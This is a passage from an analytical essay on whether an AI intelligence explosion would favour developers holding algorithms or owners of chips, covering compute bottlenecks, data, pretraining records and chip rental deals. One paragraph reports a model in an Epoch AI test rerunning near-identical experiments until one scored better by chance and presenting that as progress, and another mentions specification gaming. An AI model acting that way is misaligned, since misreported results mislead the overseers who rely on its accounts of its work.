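All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. If a leader uses a model internally for four months before selling it, while a rival releases its own after one month, the rival is three months further behind than the public lag suggests. Comparisons based on when weights are published can also overstate a company's lag. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, so the company was closer to the frontier than the November date implies.

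During an intelligence explosion, a leading developer would have good reason to keep its best research model private, because customers could distill it or use it for their own research. Competitors could then get closer to the leader's public models while falling further behind its private one.

A lag of a given number of months also leaves a developer further behind when progress is faster. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Davidson and colleagues estimated for recent years, a developer three months behind has a little over half the leader's effective compute. If progress were ten times as fast, it would have about one three-hundredth of the leader's.

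A company that downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. If two companies use the same model and one has ten times as many chips, that company can run more copies of the model to do research. If software spreads as quickly as this view holds, chip owners become more important, because they have the main input that rivals cannot download.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

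Some methods help developers with many chips much more than those with few. Earlier research had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without several well-known improvements. Together, these improvements made training less than ten times more efficient.

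Gundlach and colleagues then trained two designs at a range of sizes, the Transformer and the older LSTM that it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By extending such trends to larger models, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Both changes are most useful at large scale.

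Suppose a new method makes training five times as efficient for a small developer and ten times as efficient for one with ten times the compute. If both adopt it, the larger developer's advantage in effective compute grows from tenfold to twentyfold. A small developer might also fail to recognise a good idea because the gain looks unimpressive in the experiments it can run.

This result depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and frontier models are many thousands of times larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced the 22,000-fold estimate, looked for methods whose benefits grow with scale in this way and found that they contributed negligibly. But it relied on published results from many different models, while Gundlach and colleagues tested the designs directly, which is better evidence at the scales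 they tested.

Google's researchers published both crucial methods, so neither was a secret. Scale reduces what a developer with few chips can gain from copying, but it doesn't protect against a rival with just as many. It would slow the spread of AI research to small companies and most countries more than its spread between companies such as OpenAI and Google.

### Secrecy and automated research

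Frontier developers now publish little about how they train their best models. CSET finds that outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies among the biggest unknowns. Rivals who cannot tell how fast a leader is improving may not realise how much they have to copy.

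Automation could stop some of the remaining leaks because, as Kokotajlo argued, few if any people would still know the important secrets. But an automated company would keep nearly all its expertise in its research models and their records, so one theft could take far more than any departing employee does now.

With fewer leaks, rivals would depend more on their own AI to rediscover methods, and so far AI is not very good at this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access.

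Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, or 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much its method slowed training. That method seems to have come from earlier work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement. It reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then presented this as progress.

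Newer models that had probably seen the published paper during training did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra built a partial version of the human method, while Claude Fable 5.1 gave up on it after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. These results suggest that a leaked written description of a method may be of limited use to a company without skilled people or AI to make it work.

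The test covers only one method, and a human team might not have found that method on request either. There is also some evidence that AI can do better when it gets a quick, clear score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable set a record for training a small image-recognition model quickly, partly by using new ideas. The older models in the same trial mostly adjusted the length of training.

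A leader whose AI cannot invent important methods does not clearly have an advantage, because it still depends on people, who can leave or share what they know. The most dangerous period would come if the leader's AI became good at inventing methods while its rivals' AI could not yet reproduce the results. The length of that period would depend on how quickly rivals obtained comparable models, which can be estimated only roughly from publicly known lags between developers.

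### Who holds the data

Data can be much easier to withhold than algorithms, because a useful collection may contain millions of records, too many for any employee to remember. It can also stay secret after a company publishes a model. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose makers also release the training data and code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with full information about its training data.

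The judgements about replacement in the table below are rough.

| Kind of data | Main holders | Could AI-generated data replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public text and code | Anyone who collects it | Largely in mathematics and programming, less elsewhere |
| User interactions | Companies with popular AI products | Partly, with simulated users |
| Training environments | Frontier developers and specialist suppliers | Largely for software tasks |
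| Experiment logs | Frontier developers | Only by repeating the experiments |
| Robot data | Robot makers and companies that run robots | Partly, with simulated robots |
| Chipmaking process records | TSMC, ASML, Zeiss and memory makers | Very little |

Public text gives no developer a lasting advantage, but demand for data is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open-weight models has roughly tripled every year since 2022. As developers use up public text, data that others can withhold becomes more valuable.

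A company learns from user interactions where its model fails and which answers people prefer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on this feedback could be the first technical area in which closed developers clearly dominate. When customers run an open-weight model on their own computers, its maker never sees what they do with it. The most useful interactions for automating AI research are probably those of a frontier developer's own researchers, and competitors cannot buy that data.

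Training environments are simulated tasks that a model practises and is scored on, such as a copy of a business program with a list of things to do. Specialist companies can sell the same environments to several developers, so buyers get no exclusive advantage unless they pay for exclusivity. Governments could restrict these sales, and Lambert's *Podcast #21* (2026) lists whether American data companies should sell to China as a topic for debate. Restrictions on environments would be harder to enforce than restrictions on chips, because a buyer could copy the files and pass them on.

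Experiment logs record what a developer tried, including what failed. If one idea in ten works and each costs the same to test, a rival with the logs can avoid nine-tenths of the expense. A rival that learns only the successful method saves as much on that method, but the logs can also help train AI systems to judge which new ideas are worth testing. Lifland expects this kind of judgement, or "research taste", to drive a very fast explosion.

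AI-generated data reduces a developer's dependence on other companies' data most in fields such as programming, where a computer can check the answers. A developer that generates its own exercises uses compute in place of outside data, so control moves from those who hold data to those who hold chips. Researchers disagree about whether data will limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite both predictions that a shortage of high-quality data will hold back AI and findings that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of existing data.

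Physical data are much harder to replace. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* names the need to collect data from real-world experiments as a possible limit on AI progress. A simulated robot can practise millions of movements cheaply, but someone still has to check that the movements work with real objects. China's factory robots could provide some data on handling real objects, but their work is repetitive, so the data would vary little.

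Chipmakers' records are the most secure of all. They show how each factory's machines, chemicals and settings affect the number of working chips it produces, and a model trained on public text cannot calculate most of this. An AI developer that wanted to improve chip production would have to buy access from a company like TSMC, steal the records or run a factory long enough to collect its own.

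## Can AI software keep improving faster without more chips?

The case for a single winner depends on software continuing to improve rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. As of December 2026, the evidence does not settle whether it can. AI has sped up AI research, but developers were adding chips the whole time, so nobody has yet seen how far automated research can go without more chips.

### The condition for acceleration

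Better AI software adds to research effort, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ideas to find. Progress accelerates if research effort grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

In the growth equation for the two firms, g = k · C^λ · A^(λ−β), each doubling of software efficiency A multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ because research effort grows, and divides it by 2^β because further gains become harder. If λ is 1 and returns to research are 1.2, a doubling of efficiency doubles research effort and makes further gains 1.8 times as hard, so progress speeds up by about 12%. With λ still at 1 but returns of 0.8, further gains become 2.4 times as hard, and progress slows by about 16%.

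Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links. Better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better software. Acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. Because the condition multiplies the three terms, a low value for any one of them can stop the process.

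The links can also weaken over time. Suppose training a model involves two computations that each take half of the chips' time. If AI cuts one of them to almost no time but cannot improve the other, overall efficiency at most doubles. Some improvements are also limited because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that ends once AI has finished the work it does best.

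The loop needs only models that are good at improving algorithms. Progress could therefore speed up in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, while other abilities lagged behind. A developer in that position would have a large lead in software research but might not be ahead in military planning or persuasion.

### How a shortage of experiments could break the loop

The equation for the two firms counts only researchers' work as research effort. But researchers also have to test their ideas, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests. How much this limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. If the elasticity is above one, additional researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below one, research effort reaches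 a ceiling no matter how many researchers the company adds.

Economists often describe such a process with the formula

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where F is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity. With all quantities set to 1 at the start, γ is compute's initial share of research spending. If σ is below one and labour becomes unlimited, research effort rises to γ^(−σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level. The table shows this ceiling for two values of γ. The higher one fits an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

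| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if compute is half of research spending | Ceiling if compute is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the starting effort | 1.5 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 38 times |

Knowing that the elasticity is below one is not enough to tell how soon a chip shortage would limit an explosion. At 0.9, the shortage would eventually stop it, but only after research effort had grown enormously. At 0.5, the shortage would take effect almost at once.

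If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly one, fixed compute does not cap progress, but it still makes acceleration harder. If labour accounts for half of research spending, doubling labour alone produces only half as many doublings of efficiency as doubling both labour and compute. Returns of 1.2 when both inputs grow then fall to 0.6 when only labour grows, well short of what acceleration requires.

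A severe shortage would also greatly reduce the leading firm's advantage. Suppose research effort depends only on experimental compute, returns are 1.2, and the leader's first doubling of efficiency again takes three months. After 19 months, the leader has improved its software about 8.5-fold instead of 1,000-fold. A rival with half the chips has improved about 4.5-fold, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.9 instead of 83. Under these assumptions, the leader would take about a century to reach a 1,000-fold improvement.

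The owner of the chips could then hold back a developer that owned the algorithms. Withdrawing half of the developer's chips would halve its pace, and better software would not restore it. In the original equation, where only labour counts, the developer could regain its earlier pace, but with returns of 1.2 it would need software 64 times as efficient. Chips are valuable in both cases because automated researchers run on them too.

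### Two answers from the same company data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from companies' past choices. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute by using more than 1% more compute per employee, compute and researchers are good substitutes.

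Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity at 2.58 using this method. At that value, a software explosion would be possible if returns to research were high enough.

They also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, not just computation. As models grew, each experiment took more computation, and the cost of an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

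Both estimates rest on poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The assumption weakens the second result most, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. That result then depends on how headcount moved with prices, so it deserves little weight as a measurement.

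The reasoning behind it is more persuasive. If new methods show their value only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, researchers cannot replace large tests with small ones. But if the stock of chips were fixed, the leading models would stop using more compute over time, and so would large experiments. Whitfill and Wu also assume that people and AI are equally good at predicting large-scale results from small tests. If AI became steadily better at this, a developer could learn more from each experiment, and the owner of its chips would have less power over it.

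### How much each better model helps

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI would have to help researchers for software to keep improving faster without more chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

The paper puts returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. It uses the relationship between compute and index scores to estimate the response of capability to software efficiency at 6.5. For AI software to keep improving faster without more chips, each one-unit gain in capability would then have to raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1 divided by 6.5).

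The observed productivity gain is about 9% per unit. When Anthropic released its coding agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Models have since gained 16 units, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold increase in their productivity, which is about 9% per unit, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per unit may be below 9%.

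But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If AI had made staff 1.4 times as productive by the halfway point, later gains would average 14% per unit, just below the threshold.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the productivity figure, because it depends on returns to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, compares published estimates of these returns. The last column below combines them with Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5. This comparison is rough because the studies measure research inputs differently.

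| Basis of the estimate | Returns to research | Range | Productivity gain needed per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 19% |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 14% |
| Computer vision, adjusted for other software progress | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 13% |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 12% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 8% |

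With the highest of these estimates, a gain of 9% per unit would already be enough for acceleration to sustain itself, so Cunningham and colleagues' finding that it is not yet self-sustaining could be wrong even if their productivity figure is right. The estimates of returns could also be too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before, recent progress has taken more effort than the older data imply, and returns may be lower.

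As long as AI helps researchers too little to keep software progress accelerating on its own, further acceleration depends on more chips and staff, which leaves suppliers with leverage. That leverage would shrink if each new model helped researchers more than the last.

### An explosion in half of the simulations

Tadepalli's own estimate of returns, 1.07, comes from a model in which an explosion requires quick gains in both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and efficiency (how much of this work it does with a given amount of compute). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, leaving less compute for each.

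Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Together with three other estimates, this gives an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading developers grew slightly less than 2.4-fold a year. Each doubling of research effort therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed to sustain acceleration.

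To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on the length of tasks that models can complete. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If METR's tasks are typical of AI research, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the progress due to extra compute, Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The high central estimate suggests that slow efficiency gains are a more likely barrier to an explosion than tasks AI cannot do.

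Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. It reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which would lower the figure, and AI with far better research judgement than any person, which could raise it.

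Uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. The share of simulations that produced an explosion was zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

One of the four efficiency estimates is far lower than the rest. Tadepalli calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments that methods that work equally well at every scale produced only about a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 9% a year. Used alone, this estimate would put efficiency returns near 0.1 and rule out a software explosion on fixed chips. It is a poor central estimate because it covers training but not running models, and comes from a different period than the staffing data. But it shows that the case for a software explosion depends heavily on past gains not having required growing scale.

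If Tadepalli is right that efficiency is the likely limit, a government would need to slow efficiency gains by only about 6%, at the central estimate, to prevent an explosion. Such a slowdown would be hard to enforce because efficiency gains come from many small code changes that a developer can keep private.

### Better experiments and faster research

More capable AI might make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them better. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by AI and by people. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

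The success rate suggests some progress in research taste, the skill that Lifland expects to drive a very fast intelligence explosion. But it does not show how much experimental compute better decisions would save.

Better decisions would also help less if AI could not come up with important new ideas. When Epoch AI tested whether leading models could invent a training method, the models did poorly even with ample compute.

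According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the test results. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

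Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI adds much more research labour than he had expected. He thinks the findings are evidence against the most extreme view about experimental compute, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But they do not test the milder view, which he finds more plausible, that compute would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.

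Training compute was still growing, though no faster than before. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year. METR's assessment is therefore evidence that research can speed up without faster growth in chips, but it is little evidence of what would happen if that growth stopped. A supplier would not prevent the acceleration METR observed by holding Anthropic's chip purchases to their current growth rate, but it might by cutting off sales.

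In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of LessWrong posts, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist disputes that AI systems doing research caused the speed-up at all. The blogger points out that OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason by trial and error. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's faster progress began in late 2025 and could be the same one-time gain arriving later. METR also thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, so the two accounts differ mainly on what has sustained the pace since.

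### What OpenAI's pretraining record shows

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how poorly it does so. Lower loss usually means a better starting point for later training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers use the measure to set shared limits on AI progress.

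*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Some of the sudden improvement may have come from OpenAI catching up after a long delay. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but greatly by GPT-6.2. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems around March 2026, applied two years of human research at once, and then used the extra chips it had accumulated. This explanation doesn't require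 AI to have done any of the research.

METR's chart plots loss against release dates, not training compute, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from added chips. A calculation with assumed figures gives a rough idea. Suppose the effective compute behind OpenAI's pretraining doubled each year before 2026, and each doubling lowers loss by the same amount. A fall seven times as steep then implies seven doublings a year, or about 38-fold growth in nine months. The industry's training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so catching up on two missed years would provide 16- to 25-fold growth. That catch-up would explain about four-fifths of the fall in loss, or about half if effective compute had tripled each year before 2026 instead.

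In practice, later doublings usually lower loss by less, so OpenAI probably needed a larger increase than this, and better methods may have contributed more. But added compute could plausibly explain much of the fall, so the record is weak evidence that software can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. OpenAI's lead in pretraining depends on its chip supply if compute was the main cause, but if better methods were, rivals with as many chips could remain behind until they discovered or copied them.

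Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own curve in reply and pointed out that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Software progress can therefore be rapid while loss hardly changes.

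In 2026, OpenAI's loss may have started falling faster without a matching acceleration in broader capabilities. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. A sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls therefore does not mean that AI progress accelerated sevenfold. METR's tentative explanation for the gap is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

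### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most informative test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper. Developers could spend even less by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Other measurements would show whether past gains depended on scale and how quickly efficiency is improving now.

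| Measurement | Result that would favour owners of algorithms | Result that would favour owners of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Progress when a team gets twice the AI labour but no more experimental compute | Nearly as much as with twice of both | Hardly more than before |
| Gains from new training methods at several model sizes | About the same at every size | Much larger for the biggest models |
| Compute used to train each model in OpenAI's loss record | Grew too little to explain the fall in loss | Grew enough to explain most of it |
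| Compute needed to run the latest models at a fixed level of ability | Falls faster than research effort grows | Falls more slowly than research effort grows |

Developers already have much of this information, but sharing it can help their competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's record shows rivals more clearly where the company stands. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. A leading developer could therefore learn well before its suppliers or any government that it no longer needed more chips.

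## Who commands AI chips: owners, renters and host countries

Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to xAI, which makes the Grok models and has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors. SpaceX owns the chips, Anthropic decides what they compute, and the United States has legal authority over both companies and the building.

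The deal gave Anthropic a large number of chips within weeks, without waiting for TSMC to make more, but Anthropic could also lose them. Judging who would control an intelligence explosion therefore requires knowing more than who owns the most chips.

### The terms of the Colossus contract

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The payments covered Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, a newer site in the same city. Colossus 1 had over 220,000 Nvidia chips when the deal began. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts them as about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

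The companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what each company told the US securities regulator. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The 90-day clause remains, but neither company can use it until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so SpaceX cannot use it to take back any chips before about April 2027.

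SpaceX may have had little use for Colossus 1 itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled to connect the site to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. By contrast, SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at the newer Colossus 2, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic therefore shares that site with a model that competes with its own.

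Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the contract's short term. SpaceX also told the regulator that it could easily rent the chips to others or use them for its own models if Anthropic left. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, because a company usually has to publish contracts on which its business substantially depends. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Ending the deal would be expensive for SpaceX unless other customers paid as much.

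Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about twice as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025. Moving Colossus 1 from xAI to Anthropic, with nothing else changed, raises that to almost five times as much. If Anthropic had instead bought the same number of new chips, it would have had only 2.4 times as much. Renting from a rival changes the balance more than buying because the rival loses the compute that the renter gains, and the change reverses just as sharply if the owner reclaims its chips.

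### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A few cloud and internet companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter of all AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Epoch AI calculates that the five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

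To estimate ownership, Epoch AI starts with the chips that Nvidia, Google and other designers have delivered, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Nvidia, for example, has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds in low-precision arithmetic. Google's seventh-generation AI chip, or TPU, counts as about 2.3 H100s. When a developer rents chips, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company.

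Use is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's use from its power capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calculates how many Nvidia chips of each generation that could run, which gives a total of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports a separate estimate of 1.64 million, based on OpenAI's cloud spending. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it comes mainly from a memo for investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity.

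The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Company | Owned | Used by its own frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 | 1.58 (range 1.01–2.55) |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | No estimate |
| Amazon | About 2.5 | No estimate |
| Meta | About 2.3 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| Oracle | Just over 1 | No estimate |
| xAI | At least 0.55 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |
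| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| All Chinese companies | Just over 1 | No estimate |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the first counts chips sold and the second counts chips in operation. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Under those assumptions, OpenAI had 11% to 15% of operating compute. The five developers with estimates in the table together had about 38% with a three-month delay and just over half with a six-month delay. Epoch AI judges that they probably had less than half.

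Meta and Google use many of the remaining chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and smaller developers and companies running open-weight models use some of the rest. A leading developer with enough money could therefore expand by taking over existing chips, as Anthropic did in Memphis.

China's 5% share leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips would probably add little. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024, equal to about half a percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025. Rented chips could add more. Even so, China seems to have started 2026 well below the 12% of world compute that *AI 2027* gave it for the middle of the year.

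These are the most recent estimates of who holds AI chips, but they are quickly going out of date. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, more than it spent in all of 2025.

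### Could two companies end up using most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used nearly a fifth of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what could happen if they kept growing faster than everyone else. Suppose two companies start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's compute triples. Their compute grows a third faster than the total, so after t years their share is

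20% × (4/3)^t

They reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in about five.

This could happen faster or slower under newer figures. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the world's stock of AI computing power would eventually grow at the same rate. The table shows how much the result depends on these growth rates.

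| Yearly growth of the two companies | Yearly growth of world compute | Time to reach 40% | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 4 years | 8 years |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | Never | Never |

An 80% share would be harder to reach than the arithmetic makes it look. In Epoch AI's version, the two companies need about 30% of the compute the world adds in the first year and about 95% of what it adds in the fifth. Everyone else, including Google, Meta, all governments and all Chinese companies, would have to share the other 5%, or the two leaders would have to rent chips from them. Neither is likely unless AI has become so profitable that the leaders can outbid almost everyone. Epoch AI presents the calculation as a naive illustration, and expects the leaders' growth to slow, or world production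 to speed up, as the leaders run out of other companies' chips to take over.

If OpenAI and Anthropic had 80% of the compute but kept renting as they do now, the hyperscalers would still own the chips. The hyperscalers would have few other customers to replace them, so the two developers would have a lot of bargaining power over prices. They would have less protection against an owner that wanted the chips for its own AI.

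### What an owner could do to a tenant

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of Anthropic's compute and also compete with it, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In October, Anthropic warned investors that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from its orders. All three have also invested in Anthropic and use its models, so they would lose something if it failed.

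An owner that wanted to slow a tenant down could deliver new chips late, keep the newest ones for itself or decline to renew a contract. It would probably try one of these before cutting the tenant off. In a shortage, the tenant would struggle to prove that a late delivery was deliberate.

Long contracts only partly protect renters. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. Normally, this gives the cloud providers a strong reason to deliver on time. But a provider that expected far larger profits from its own superhuman AI might forgo the rent.

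A clause like SpaceX's would let an owner legally withdraw on 90 days' notice, and how much a tenant can do in that time depends on how fast AI is improving. In the earlier illustration with two firms and returns of 1.2, the leader's software doubles in efficiency in the first three months. After it has improved 1,000-fold, it improves about 12-fold in the next 90 days, so a tenant given notice at that stage could still make a great deal of progress before leaving.

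An owner that understood this might break the contract instead. A court could award damages, but probably not before the race was over, and even tens of billions of dollars would be a small price for a decisive lead. The stronger deterrent is that if Amazon or Microsoft shut out one large customer to help its own AI, every other customer would have reason to leave. That matters less to a company like SpaceX, whose cloud business is new, or to any owner that believes it is about to win.

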